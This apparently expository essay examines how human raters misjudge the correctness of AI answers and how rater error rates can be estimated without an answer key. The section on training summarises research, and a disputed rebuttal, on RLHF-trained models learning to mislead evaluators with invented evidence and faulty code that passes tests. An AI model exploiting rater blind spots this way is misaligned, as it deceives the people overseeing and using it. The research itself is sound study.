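The share of people who find an answer toxic is easily confused with the probability that it is toxic. Liu (2023), in *The Importance of Human-Labeled Data in the Era of LLMs*, imagines that four of six reviewers call a model's answer toxic, and concludes that the answer is 67% likely to contain toxic information. That figure is a rough estimate of the share of people who would object, which is the right target if toxicity is defined by how many people object. But if a policy defines toxicity, the chance of a violation also depends on how accurate the reviewers are and how common violations are. If independent reviewers flag 90% of violations and 20% of harmless answers, four flags out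 of six mean an 86% chance of a violation when half of all answers are violations, but a 42% chance when one in ten is.

### A culture's answer key

Anthropologists have a version of this problem when they question people about an unfamiliar culture. Batchelder and Romney (1988), in *Test Theory Without an Answer Key*, show how to score such a questionnaire without knowing the correct answers. Their method, now called cultural consensus theory, assumes that one answer key applies to everyone questioned, that informants answer independently of one another given that key, and that each informant's competence is the same on every question.

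In the simplest version, informant i knows the answer with probability Dᵢ, called competence, and otherwise tosses a coin. Two informants then give the same answer with probability

(1 + DᵢDⱼ)/2

Two people with competence 0.8 agree on 82% of yes-or-no questions, and two people with competence 0.3 agree on about 55%. Everyone's competence can therefore be estimated from how often each pair agrees. A weighted vote then produces the answer key, and a person with competence D gets a weight of ln((1 + D)/(1 − D)). Someone with competence 0.9 has a weight of 2.94 and can outvote two people with competence 0.5, who have 1.10 each.

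Batchelder and Romney call the answers in this key "culturally correct", and they may or may not be facts. In a companion paper, *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) gave 41 students 40 true-or-false general-knowledge questions. The method recovered the right answer to all but one. Most of the students believed that the star of *Spartacus* was called Burton (it was Kirk Douglas), so the inferred key was wrong on that question.

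The other case comes from a town in Guatemala, where 24 people sorted 27 diseases into contagious and not contagious. They agreed closely, with an average competence of 0.82, and the method classified every disease with more than 99.99% confidence. Seventeen of the 24 said that polio is not contagious. With informants of roughly equal competence, a 17–7 vote makes "not contagious" the answer in the key. That probably describes the town's beliefs accurately, but polio is contagious. A model calibrated to these informants would give "polio is contagious" a confidence of 0.29 and have no error by that standard.

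Competence in this theory therefore means knowing what the group believes, so someone who has learned the group's mistakes scores higher than someone who hasn't.

The method can detect when a group has no shared key. The same study asked informants which diseases need "hot" or "cold" remedies, a distinction many writers had thought was widely believed in Latin America. If everyone answers from one key, a single factor, competence, should explain most of the pattern of agreement. For the contagion questions, the largest factor explained 69% of the variation and the next explained 8%. For the hot and cold questions, the figures were 23% and 20%, and Romney and colleagues concluded that the informants shared no coherent set of beliefs about these remedies. Later versions of the theory also allow for subgroups with incompatible keys, which Gürkan and Suchow describe as multiple "ground truths"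 in *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023).

### Can a 60–40 split show which case one is in?

Raters can disagree about a question of fact in the same way they disagree about a matter of taste, as two invented examples show.

In the first case, ten people check twenty answers to puzzles like this one: A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much is the ball? Every answer contains the tempting mistake, such as 10 cents instead of 5 for this puzzle. Six people do the quick subtraction and accept all twenty answers, while the other four work the puzzles out properly and reject all twenty.

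In the second, ten readers judge whether each of twenty jokes of the same kind is acceptable. Six don't mind that kind of joke and accept all twenty, while four find it offensive and reject all twenty.

Both examples produce the same table of 200 verdicts, with six rows of ones and four rows of zeros, so no statistic computed from the table can distinguish them. A model that gives every item 0.60 is perfectly calibrated to raters in both. Yet the true chance of being correct is zero for the puzzles, while for the jokes there may be nothing to find out beyond the split. A 60–40 split on a factual question also doesn't show which side is right, because 40% of people could be wrongly rejecting correct answers.

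Asking raters for more detailed answers doesn't necessarily show whether their agreement is the right target. *Addressing the Binning Problem in Calibration Assessment through Scalar Annotations* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2024) suggests asking people for a number on a scale, such as the probability that a statement is true, instead of collecting many yes-or-no votes. This could distinguish ten people who are each 60% sure of an answer from six who are certain of it and four who are certain of the other. But people who get the bat-and-ball puzzle wrong can be just as certain as people who know what they find offensive.

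Whether agreement among raters is the right target depends on what the question means, and in particular on whether anything besides opinion could show the raters to be wrong. Redoing a sum or doing a biopsy could show that they were wrong about an answer or a diagnosis. When raters judge whether a comment is offensive, the developer has to decide whether the written policy is meant to settle the matter, preferably before collecting any labels.

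How to score a model depends on whether there is a fact to find. If there isn't, Resnick and colleagues recommend scoring the model against each rater separately and averaging the scores. If there is a fact and somebody has established it, they recommend scoring against that fact. If nobody has established it, and every error matters equally, they find no justified way to score a model on human labels. Scoring against a panel of three raters can rank two models in the wrong order even when scoring against one rater ranks them correctly.

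They think this last situation is uncommon, partly because obvious errors usually do more harm than borderline ones. That seems doubtful for a language model's factual answers. Users will probably accept many of the same wrong answers raters accept, so the errors raters miss could easily do more harm than the obvious ones.

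## In what patterns do people misjudge correctness?

The worked examples so far used invented error rates. To measure real ones, researchers need answers whose correctness they have established without relying on the judgments being tested, for example by running code, consulting an answer key or planting errors. In most of the studies below, people accepted between 30% and 70% of incorrect answers. The rate depends heavily on the kind of mistake and the wording of the answer, and possibly on how developers trained the model that wrote it.

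### Different rates for correct and incorrect answers

One of the cleaner measurements of a and b comes from programming. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an assertion written by a language model. An assertion is a line of code stating something that must hold for the function's output, and it is incorrect if some valid output breaks it. Two-thirds of the programmers were professional developers. Across 719 judgments, the participants accepted 73.9% of the correct assertions and 51.0% of the incorrect ones, so b = 0.74 and a = 0.51.

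At these rates, a programmer's verdict is weak evidence of whether an assertion is correct. If half of all assertions are correct, one that a programmer accepts has a 59% chance of being correct. If the rates were the same for every assertion, confidence trained on these verdicts would range from 0.51 for an assertion that is certainly wrong to 0.74 for one that is certainly right.

Accuracy varied widely between functions. One function returns the elements that two lists have in common, each listed once. Its incorrect assertion fails when the first list contains a repeated element, and only 10% of the programmers who saw it noticed, while 92% accepted the correct assertion for the same function. For a function called match_parens, 82% rejected the incorrect assertion but only 18% accepted the correct one. Each of these figures is rough because it comes from about 14 people. Still, the differences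 are so large that the overall a and b could be quite different for a set of functions other than these 26.

Programmers also took longer when they caught an incorrect assertion (123 seconds on average) than when they wrongly accepted one (97 seconds). Kaufman and colleagues suggest that people may lean towards accepting AI output, or that finding a flaw may be harder than confirming that there is none.

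### Small errors and missing steps

Some questions fool many more people than others, even when all the questions look easy. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) had four people answer each of 315 elementary questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Overall, 80.3% of the answers were correct. All four answers were correct on 50.5% of the questions, compared with about 42% expected if every question were equally hard, so the mistakes clustered on particular questions. Some of the clustering may come from ambiguous questions, which the researchers later removed. These people were solving problems rather than judging answers, but a rater who can't solve a problem has to judge its answer on other grounds.

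The size of an error matters too. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience reviewed scores that an AI system had given to teaching videos on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. The researchers had secretly changed 34 of the scores by at least two points on a five-point scale, and they analysed the 26 changes that they judged to be valid tests. They told the raters that the assistant could be wrong, but not that any scores had been changed. The raters disagreed with the planted scores in 44% of 312 ratings, and with scores close to the reference in 10% of ratings. If anything short of disagreement counts as acceptance, a = 0.56 for the planted scores and b = 0.90 for the scores close to the reference.

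The raters caught 29% of planted scores that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off, the largest errors. A single researcher set the reference scores after reading the AI's comments, which makes the 10% figure less reliable. The results for planted errors are more reliable because the researchers kept only errors that a rater could verify from the video.

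A video on meiosis in the same study contained an error that nobody had planted. The narrator says that DNA replication happens in Prophase I, but it happens earlier, during interphase. All 12 raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct before they saw the AI's comments, though one wrote that they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

People are especially likely to miss errors of omission. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) gave each of 800 online participants one AI-written explanation of a moral judgment about a picture and a short text. The moral questions are debatable, but the researchers inserted the reasoning errors themselves and had two people check them. Participants missed the error in 60.6% of explanations that skipped a crucial step, compared with 33.7% of those with an invented detail and 31.0% of those that contradicted themselves. They also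 reported an error in 15.5% of the error-free explanations. Unlike a contradiction, a missing step gives the reader no text to point to. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have thought the missing step too obvious to state, so the misses were not necessarily all due to carelessness.

Omissions were also the most common error in explanations that six models wrote without tampering. A false-acceptance rate measured on an even mix of error types would therefore underestimate the rate for those models.

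### One false sentence among true ones

Long answers raise a further problem because they can be mostly right but still contain errors. A summary usually counts as faithful only if the source document supports every sentence. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) suspected in *Averaging Bias* that raters instead accept a summary when most of its sentences are supported. A three-sentence summary with one false sentence scores 0 under the usual standard, but its sentences average 0.67, which may be enough for raters to accept it.

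Public datasets usually record one human label for the whole summary, so the researchers had five language models judge each sentence separately. The human labels correlated better with the average of the sentence judgments than with the strict rule for all five models on two datasets and for three of the five models on the other two.

Mistaken flags from the language models could also produce this pattern, because a single one is enough to fail a summary under the strict rule but barely moves the average. To check, the researchers had a person label 492 sentences and found that each model's error rate was too low to produce the pattern.

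They also looked for mislabelled summaries directly. In a dataset called AggreFact-Other, all five models flagged at least one sentence in 40% of the summaries that humans had accepted. A reviewer confirmed 22 of 28 flagged sentences as errors. On the other three datasets, the models flagged 2%, 7% and 14% of accepted summaries, and the reviewer confirmed between half and nine-tenths of the flagged sentences. The samples are small, and the percentages are shares of accepted summaries, so they don't show what share of flawed summaries the raters accepted. Calculating that would also require knowing how many flawed summaries the raters rejected.

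If raters do average correctness across the sentences of an answer, a single false-acceptance rate makes little sense for long answers. For example, a rater who accepts any summary that is at least half right will always accept one in which a third of the sentences are false and always reject one in which all of them are.

### Tone, citations and explanations

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) gave early evidence that tone affects judgments of fact. The researchers had models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, sometimes with a hidden instruction to sound assertive or cautious. Crowd workers marked the errors in 1,500 outputs, and the researchers labelled 300 examples themselves to estimate the correct labels.

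The crowd workers found too few factual errors overall, missing more when the writing was assertive and fewer when it was cautious. They thought cautious outputs contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious outputs were shorter and made fewer claims. The study compares total error counts, so it doesn't separate errors the workers missed from correct claims they marked as errors. The researchers also knew what they were looking for when they made the reference labels.

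People's general impression of a text seems to affect how they judge its facts. When Hosking and colleagues showed crowd workers a text paired with the wrong request, the workers reported more factual errors in it, even though the request doesn't change whether the facts are right.

In a later, more tightly controlled study of tone, Park and colleagues changed only marker words, such as "might" to "definitely", and assigned the versions at random. Participants reported an error in 50.4% of hedged explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. These figures appear to combine flawed and clean explanations, since detection averaged about 58% across the three kinds of planted error. The lower rate for confident explanations therefore probably reflects fewer false alarms as well as more missed errors.

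Citations can have a much larger effect. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer 16 questions each. The physicians then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, said whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own answer. In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician was initially right and the AI was wrong. Physicians gave up their correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one source supported the AI, compared with 2 of the 25 where they thought none did.

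It was reasonable for the physicians to follow the citations. The AI was right on 92.9% of questions where most physicians saw support in at least one source and on 65.8% of the rest, and its help raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. The study doesn't show whether the citations caused the switches, because a physician who was already wavering may have read the sources more generously. But raters will rely on a cue that works well on average, and a model that learned to make wrong answers look well sourced would get better ratings for them.

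Explanations can mislead in a similar way. In the programming study, a comment that left out part of what the assertion required lowered accuracy to 54.3%, compared with 62.7% when there was no comment at all. It also raised the programmers' average confidence from 3.99 to 4.25 out of 5. (The gap in accuracy was statistically clear only in comparison with complete comments.)

There is less evidence on length. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators of AI answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations. They also found the work overwhelming, which may have led them to use these shortcuts.

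Confidence doesn't always persuade people. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) looked at AI judgments about whether someone was lying. In the high-accuracy condition, people's ratings differed by an average of 26 points from a very confident accusation, but by only 15 from a very confident judgment of honesty. So if a developer used factual answers to work out an adjustment for assertiveness, that adjustment could be in the wrong direction for accusations.

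### Do raters know when they are wrong?

In the programming study, programmers were about as confident when they misjudged an assertion as when they judged it correctly. Their average confidence was between 3.98 and 4.14 out of 5 in both cases, whether or not the assertion itself was correct. Developers would therefore have gained very little by giving less weight to less confident judgments. Experience and skill in Python didn't predict accuracy either.

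Evidence from senior academics supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, asked 48 journal editors and editorial board members to sort short descriptions of management research into four tiers of quality. They chose the right tier in 36.2% of 384 ratings, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Neither confidence, career stage nor familiarity with the topic predicted who was right.

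"Right" here means matching the tier of the journal that published the work. The editors saw the research question and theory but not the methods or results, so an editor could judge the idea well and still miss the tier. The study also trained language models on past publications. The models were more accurate than the editors, and more confident when they were right. But they were calibrated to journal tier, which may not match the quality of the research.

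People can be overconfident even on questions designed to make them unsure. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) used 30 two-choice questions written to be hard and to leave people uncertain. People got 47% of them right, slightly worse than guessing, but their average confidence was 64.3%. Because the questions were selected this way, the result doesn't show whether people are overconfident in general. It does suggest that raters may not notice when their judgments are no better than guesses.

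### How training changes the error rates

The answers discussed so far came from models that did not change while people judged them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict human approval, then train a language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If raters approve of some wrong answers, the language model may learn to produce more answers like them.

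Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured raters' errors in judging a model's answers before and after the model was trained with RLHF. In one task, 35 freelancers had three minutes to decide whether the model had chosen the correct one of two answers to a question about a long story, which they could consult. In the other, 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. Each task used 250 questions with known answers. To make the comparison fair, the researchers calculated how often raters accepted wrong answers using only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

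On the story questions, false acceptance rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model built for the task and from 46.7% to 70.2% with a general one. On the programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The models were barely more accurate after training, but they backed wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote.

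Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later raised serious criticisms of the training setup. They went through the code and found that the reward models for the story task never saw the story, and that the model in training saw so little of it that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. The model could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and could earn reward only by sounding convincing. Wen's team replied that limited information was part of the design, since human evaluators have limited information too.

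Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three setups, using the full story, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, and did not repeat the part with human raters. They found that training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. Still, people were worse at judging the original models' wrong answers after those models were trained. It is unclear how often ordinary training produces models like that, but even the critics consider the underlying risk plausible.

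The false-acceptance rate can rise even if no answer becomes more persuasive. Suppose a model makes 100 errors of contradiction and 100 of omission, and raters miss 31.0% of the contradictions and 60.6% of the omissions, the rates Park and colleagues measured. The overall false-acceptance rate is then 45.8%. If training on verdicts removes 90 of the contradictions, because raters usually catch those, but none of the omissions, the rate rises to 57.9%. That is an increase of 12 points, even though the model makes fewer errors and raters are no worse at spotting either kind.

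This pattern damages calibration the most, because rates measured before training no longer hold after it. Suppose a model is right half the time both before and after training, and raters accept 80% of its correct answers throughout (an invented figure). If false acceptance rises from 41.0% to 65.1%, raters accept 60.5% of all answers before training and 72.6% after. A developer who set the new acceptance rate equal to a + (b − a)p, using the old values of a and b, would get p = 0.81 and conclude that accuracy had risen from 50% to 81%, although it hadn't changed.

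Confidence trained on the new verdicts would have the same error, assigning 0.65 instead of 0.41 to an answer that is certainly wrong. Difficulty and style also change the rates from answer to answer, but a developer can measure those effects on a sample and expect them to hold for similar answers. Training on approval changes the answers themselves and favours wrong answers that raters accept. The developer would have to measure a and b again on the trained model's answers, and after each further round of training.

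| Pattern | Study | Raters and judgments | Incorrect answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different rates by class | Kaufman and colleagues | 86 programmers, 719 judgments | 51% (90% for one function) | 26% |
| Difficulty: size of the error | Dong and colleagues | 12 people with teaching experience, 312 ratings of planted errors | 56% overall; 71% for the smallest errors, 45% for the largest | 10% |
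| Difficulty: kind of error | Park and colleagues | 800 online participants, one judgment each | 61% for omissions, 34% for inventions, 31% for contradictions | 16% |
| Difficulty: one false sentence among true ones | Zhang and colleagues | Existing labels in four datasets | No rate; five models flagged 2–40% of accepted summaries | No rate |
| Style: assertive tone | Hosking and colleagues | Crowd workers, 1,500 outputs | No rate; more factual errors missed in assertive text | No rate |
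| Style: apparent support from a citation | Chanda and colleagues | 46 physicians, 48 decisions where the physician was right and the AI wrong | 65% with apparent support, 8% without | Not applicable to these 48 decisions |
| Training on approval (disputed setup) | Wen and colleagues | 35 freelancers and 10 students, 250 questions per task | 41% → 65% and 47% → 70% (stories); 30% → 48% (programs) | No rate |

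## Can raters' error rates be learned without an answer key?

The studies in the previous section measured a and b directly. A developer who has only verdicts can't do that, but still needs the two rates to know how far a model's confidence is from the truth. Sometimes the developer can work them out from how raters agree and disagree.

Whether the verdicts alone are enough depends on identifiability. An unknown quantity is identifiable if the distribution of the observable data fixes it uniquely, so that enough data would reveal it. If two different values of a produce the same distribution of verdicts, a is not identifiable, and collecting more verdicts won't help. A useful first check is to compare the number of unknowns with the number of independent quantities that can be computed from the verdicts. If there are more unknowns, many different sets of values will usually fit.

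### One rater

Take the earlier batch in which half the answers have confidence 0.27, half have 0.865, and raters accept them at exactly those rates. Each answer has one verdict. Here are three explanations that fit:

| Raters | Share correct at confidence 0.27 | Share correct at confidence 0.865 | ECE against truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect (a = 0, b = 1) | 0.27 | 0.865 | 0 |
| a = 0.20, b = 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.128 |
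| a = 0.27, b = 0.865 | 0 | 1 | 0.203 |

The verdicts look the same in all three worlds. Any a up to 0.27 also fits, with any b of at least 0.865, so the ECE against truth could be anything between 0 and 0.203. The verdicts provide only two acceptance rates, but there are four unknowns (a, b and the two shares). Splitting the batch into more groups doesn't help, because each new group adds one acceptance rate and one unknown share.

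Hanada and Futami prove that this happens whenever there is one rater and the acceptance rates stay clear of 0 and 1. In their example, confidence is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the same verdicts are compatible with an ECE of 0.125 or 0.156. The problem also arises with more than two labels. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2023) gives a three-label case in which one set of label frequencies fits two sets of error rates. The second label has a 59% chance of being the true one under one set and a 70% chance under the other.

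Anchor points, which are answers that are certainly right or certainly wrong, would reveal the raters' error rates. Raters accept certainly wrong answers at rate a and certainly right ones at rate b, so their acceptance rates on the anchors give a and b directly. If raters accepted 20% of the wrong anchors and 90% of the right ones, the second row of the table would be correct, and the share of correct answers in the lower group would be (0.27 − 0.20) ÷ 0.70 = 0.10.

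Anchors are hard to find. *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhu, Song and Liu, 2021) explains that researchers usually pick out likely anchors with a model trained on the noisy labels. That model has to predict the label frequencies accurately, and having only a few anchors makes the estimated error rates imprecise. There may also be no anchors in the data. If a developer treated the lowest- and highest-confidence answers in this batch as anchors, they would get the third row's values, a = 0.27 and b = 0.865, even if the second row's values were the true ones.

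Anchors must also be typical of the other answers. Answers that are certainly wrong are often obviously wrong, and raters catch obvious errors more often, as they did with the planted scores for teaching videos. Using such answers as anchors would make the estimate of *a* too low.

### Two raters and two groups

When two raters judge the same answer, both can accept it, both can reject it, only the first can accept it, or only the second can. The proportions of these four outcomes add up to one, so only three are independent. But there are five unknowns: each rater's a and b, and the share of correct answers.

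Hanada and Futami describe a family of solutions that fit the same proportions. For example, suppose half the answers are correct. In one solution, the first rater judges 90% of both right and wrong answers correctly, and the second judges 65% correctly. In another, these rates are swapped. Either way, both raters accept 31% of answers, both reject 31%, and they disagree on 38%. But when they disagree, the first rater is right 83% of the time in the first solution and 17% in the second, and we can't tell from the verdicts which solution is true.

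In 1980 the statisticians Hui and Walter published a way to estimate the error rates of two medical tests without knowing who has the disease. It requires giving both tests to two populations that differ in how common the disease is. The results give three independent proportions for each population, six in all. If each test has the same error rates in both populations, there are also six unknowns: two error rates for each test and the share of people with the disease in each population. Hanada and Futami apply this design to a model's answers, which they split into a low-confidence group and a high-confidence group.

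An invented example shows how the solution works:

| Group | Rater 1 accepts | Rater 2 accepts | Both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 0.270 | 0.435 | 0.13950 |
| High confidence | 0.865 | 0.7325 | 0.64525 |

Between the low and high groups, rater 1's acceptance rate rises by 0.595 and rater 2's by 0.2975. The share of correct answers changes by the same amount for both raters, so rater 2's gap b − a must be half of rater 1's.

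The next step uses their agreement. If the two verdicts were unrelated within the low group, both raters would accept 0.270 × 0.435 = 0.11745 of the answers. They actually both accept 0.13950, which is 0.02205 more. With class-conditional error and conditional independence (once the truth is fixed, one rater's verdict gives no information about the other's), the excess equals the product of the two raters' gaps times p(1 − p), where p is the group's share of correct answers. Dividing it by 0.5, the ratio of the gaps, gives an equation in rater 1's rates alone:

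(0.270 − a)(b − 0.270) = 0.0441

The high group gives (0.865 − a)(b − 0.865) = 0.023275 in the same way. Together the equations imply that a + b = 1.1 and ab = 0.18, so rater 1 has a = 0.20 and b = 0.90. Without an answer key, we can also work out that rater 2's rates are 0.40 and 0.75 and that the shares of correct answers in the two groups are 0.10 and 0.95.

The two groups must have different shares of correct answers. If the shares are close, small sampling errors in the acceptance rates cause large errors in the estimates of a and b. The split can work even if the model's confidence is uncalibrated, but the confidence must separate correct answers from incorrect ones to some extent.

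A more worrying requirement is that each rater's error rates are the same in both groups. Suppose the model is confident about wrong answers that sound right. Both raters accept 90% of correct answers in both groups, but they accept 20% of incorrect answers in the low-confidence group and 60% in the high-confidence group. The true shares of correct answers are 20% and 70%. Solving the equations as before gives a = 0.18, b = 0.84 and shares of 24% and 95%. These values reproduce all six observed numbers, and because there are also six unknowns, no data are left to check the assumptions. The developer therefore cannot tell that the 95% should be 70%.

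### Three raters

A third rater makes the second group unnecessary. Three raters can produce eight patterns of verdicts, and seven of the patterns' frequencies are independent because all eight sum to one. There are also seven unknowns: three pairs of error rates and the share of correct answers.

The standard model for this situation comes from a 1979 paper by Dawid and Skene, who wanted to recover patients' true responses from conflicting records. It has class-conditional error and conditional independence, so the probability of any pattern of verdicts is a sum of two products. For example, the probability that all three raters accept an answer is

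p·b₁b₂b₃ + (1 − p)·a₁a₂a₃

where p is again the share of correct answers. The informants in Batchelder and Romney's simplest model of a culture's beliefs are a special case, in which a rater with competence D has b = (1 + D)/2 and a = (1 − D)/2.

Acceptance rates and pairwise agreement give only six of the seven numbers, so the seventh has to come from how often all three raters accept the same answer. Suppose 70% of answers are correct and each rater has a = 0.20 and b = 0.90. Each rater then accepts 69% of answers, and any two raters both accept 57.9%. The same figures would appear if 60% of answers were correct and each rater had a = 0.297 and b = 0.952. Only the rate at which all three accept would differ, at 51.3% in the first case and 52.8% in the second.

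To turn this into a formula, let C₁₂ be the excess agreement of raters 1 and 2, as in the two-group example, and define C₁₃ and C₂₃ likewise. For each answer, take each verdict minus that rater's acceptance rate and multiply the three differences together. Let T be the average of this product over all answers. Hanada and Futami show that the raters' error rates cancel out of the following ratio:

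T² ÷ (C₁₂C₁₃C₂₃) = 1/(p(1 − p)) − 4

In the first case each C is 0.1029 and T is −0.0288, so the ratio is 0.762 and p(1 − p) = 0.21. The share of correct answers, p, is therefore 0.7 or 0.3. The excess agreement then gives the raters' gaps, and the acceptance rates give a and b.

The number of answers needed depends heavily on the raters' quality, because T is proportional to the product of their three gaps. Suppose half the answers are correct and a developer wants to estimate that share with a standard error of 0.02. With a = 0.20 and b = 0.90, a large-sample calculation gives about 1,400 answers. With a = 0.51 and b = 0.74, the rates Kaufman and colleagues measured among programmers, it gives about 900,000. The second set of rates is mathematically identifiable, but few developers could afford to estimate them with three raters.

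Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues (2019), in *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences*, combine the pairwise agreement of many raters instead of using three-way agreement. Their simplest method needs at least one near-expert for each class. Here, that means someone who almost never accepts a wrong answer and someone who almost never rejects a right one. The developer doesn't need to know which raters these are.

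### Expectation–maximisation, step by step

Dawid and Skene fitted their model with an algorithm called expectation–maximisation (EM). If the developer knew which answers were correct, they could estimate the raters' error rates by counting mistakes. If they knew the error rates instead, they could use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each answer is correct. EM starts with a guess and alternates between these two calculations.

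Suppose three raters have judged 100 answers. In the table, the starting guess is the majority vote.

| Verdicts | Answers | Starting guess | Probability correct after one round | Final probability correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three accept | 20 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Raters 1 and 2 accept, 3 rejects | 14 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Rater 3 and one other accept | 16 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Only rater 1 or only rater 2 accepts | 16 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
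| Only rater 3 accepts | 14 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| All three reject | 20 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Fifty answers count as correct by majority vote. Rater 3 accepted 36 of them (the 20 and the first 16), so the first estimate of rater 3's b is 0.72. The same counting gives a = 0.28 for rater 3, and a = 0.16 and b = 0.84 for each of the others.

Next, EM uses these rates to update the probability that each answer is correct. Raters 1 and 2 both accepted 14 answers that rater 3 rejected. If one of these answers is correct, the probability of this pattern is 0.84 × 0.84 × 0.28 = 0.198. If it is incorrect, the probability is 0.16 × 0.16 × 0.72 = 0.018. The current guess is that half of all answers are correct, so Bayes' rule gives each of these 14 answers a probability of 0.198 ÷ (0.198 + 0.018), or about 0.91, of being correct.

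Then it counts again, but each answer now counts as partly correct and partly incorrect. The answers that rater 3 accepted contribute 20 × 0.99, 16 × 0.72 and 14 × 0.09, about 32.4 correct answers out of a total of 50. Rater 3's b therefore falls from 0.72 to 0.65. The two calculations repeat until the numbers stop changing:

| Round | a and b, raters 1 and 2 | a and b, rater 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.16, 0.84 | 0.28, 0.72 |
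| 1 | 0.19, 0.81 | 0.35, 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.38, 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.39, 0.61 |
| Final | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.40, 0.60 |

The final rates match those used to generate these invented counts. Majority voting overestimated rater 3's accuracy because rater 3's own vote helped decide which answers counted as correct. When raters 1 and 2 disagreed, the majority answer was always rater 3's, so it was right only 60% of the time.

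The estimates from each round of EM fit the data at least as well as those from the last, but the algorithm can stop at a solution that is the best among nearby ones and not the best overall. Researchers therefore try several starting points or start from the result of another method.

*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) reports results on three collections of labels from paid online workers. Compared with majority voting, EM with the Dawid–Skene model cut the share of wrong labels from 34.9% to 30.0%, from 21.3% to 12.0% and from 10.3% to 7.3%. However, a method can improve the labels without getting a and b right.

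### The mirror image

One ambiguity remains no matter how many raters there are. Suppose 70% of answers are correct, and every rater accepts 20% of the incorrect answers (a = 0.20) and 90% of the correct ones (b = 0.90). If instead 30% of answers are correct, and every rater accepts 90% of the incorrect answers and 20% of the correct ones, every pattern of verdicts has the same probability. The two cases can't be distinguished from the verdicts alone, which is why the formula for three raters gave both 0.7 and 0.3.

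To choose between the two, the developer has to assume that a particular rater beats chance, meaning that b is greater than a. One rater is enough, because the others' agreement or disagreement with that rater shows whether they beat chance too. The assumption usually seems safe, but it may not be on hard material. People did slightly worse than guessing on the difficult two-choice questions described earlier. If raters are also worse than chance at judging answers to questions like those, the developer will choose the wrong solution and treat the raters' mistakes as the truth.

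Kruskal's theorem gives a more general condition, which Allman, Matias and Rhodes used in 2009 to cover a wide range of models with hidden categories. The condition uses each rater's Kruskal rank, which for right-or-wrong verdicts is 2 if the rater's a and b differ and 1 if they are equal. In the version given in Ibrahim and colleagues' review, the ranks of M raters must add up to at least 2K + M − 1 when there are K categories. For three raters and two categories, the required total is 6, which is exactly what three informative raters have. If one of them accepts right and wrong answers equally often, the total is 5 and the theorem no longer guarantees that the error rates can be learned.

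Such raters are not far-fetched. The programmers who judged assertions for match_parens accepted the correct one and the incorrect one equally often.

With four raters there are 15 independent numbers and nine unknowns, so the developer can check whether the model fits. A good fit still doesn't show that the model has divided the answers by correctness. The model finds the latent class, the hidden division of the answers that best explains the raters' agreement. If the raters all judged by polish, that division would be between polished and unpolished answers.

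### When the error rates vary from answer to answer

If rater error is item-dependent, each kind of answer x has its own three unknowns, a(x), b(x) and the true chance p(x). If the raters are interchangeable, only the number of acceptances matters, so one verdict per answer gives one number for each kind of answer, the acceptance rate. Two verdicts give two numbers and three give three, so three verdicts per answer is the fewest that could be enough.

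Liu, Cheng and Zhang proved that three informative labels per item are both necessary and sufficient to identify error rates that depend on the item, as Li, Wu and colleagues (2023) restate the theorem in *Instant*. For right-or-wrong verdicts, "informative" means that a(x) and b(x) differ. The verdicts must also be conditionally independent. Nguyen and colleagues use a different argument to show that C categories require 2C − 1 labels per item if the labels all come from the same distribution. That is also three labels for right-or-wrong verdicts, and 1,999 for a dataset with a thousand categories.

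The theorem is about the distribution of verdicts over many answers of the same kind, some correct and some not, so three verdicts on a single answer are not enough to determine whether it is true. If x completely describes one particular answer, the truth of that answer never varies, and asking more people only improves the estimate of its acceptance rate. A developer therefore still has to group answers and assume that error rates are constant within each group.

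Few datasets have three verdicts per answer. Zhu and colleagues replace the missing ones with an assumption about similarity. They assume that an item and its two nearest neighbours, as measured by a neural network's internal representation, all have the same true label. The three items' verdicts can then stand in for three verdicts on one item. If error rates are the same throughout, the probabilities that one, two and three of them accept are

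- pb + (1 − p)a for any one verdict
- pb² + (1 − p)a² for any two
- pb³ + (1 − p)a³ for all three

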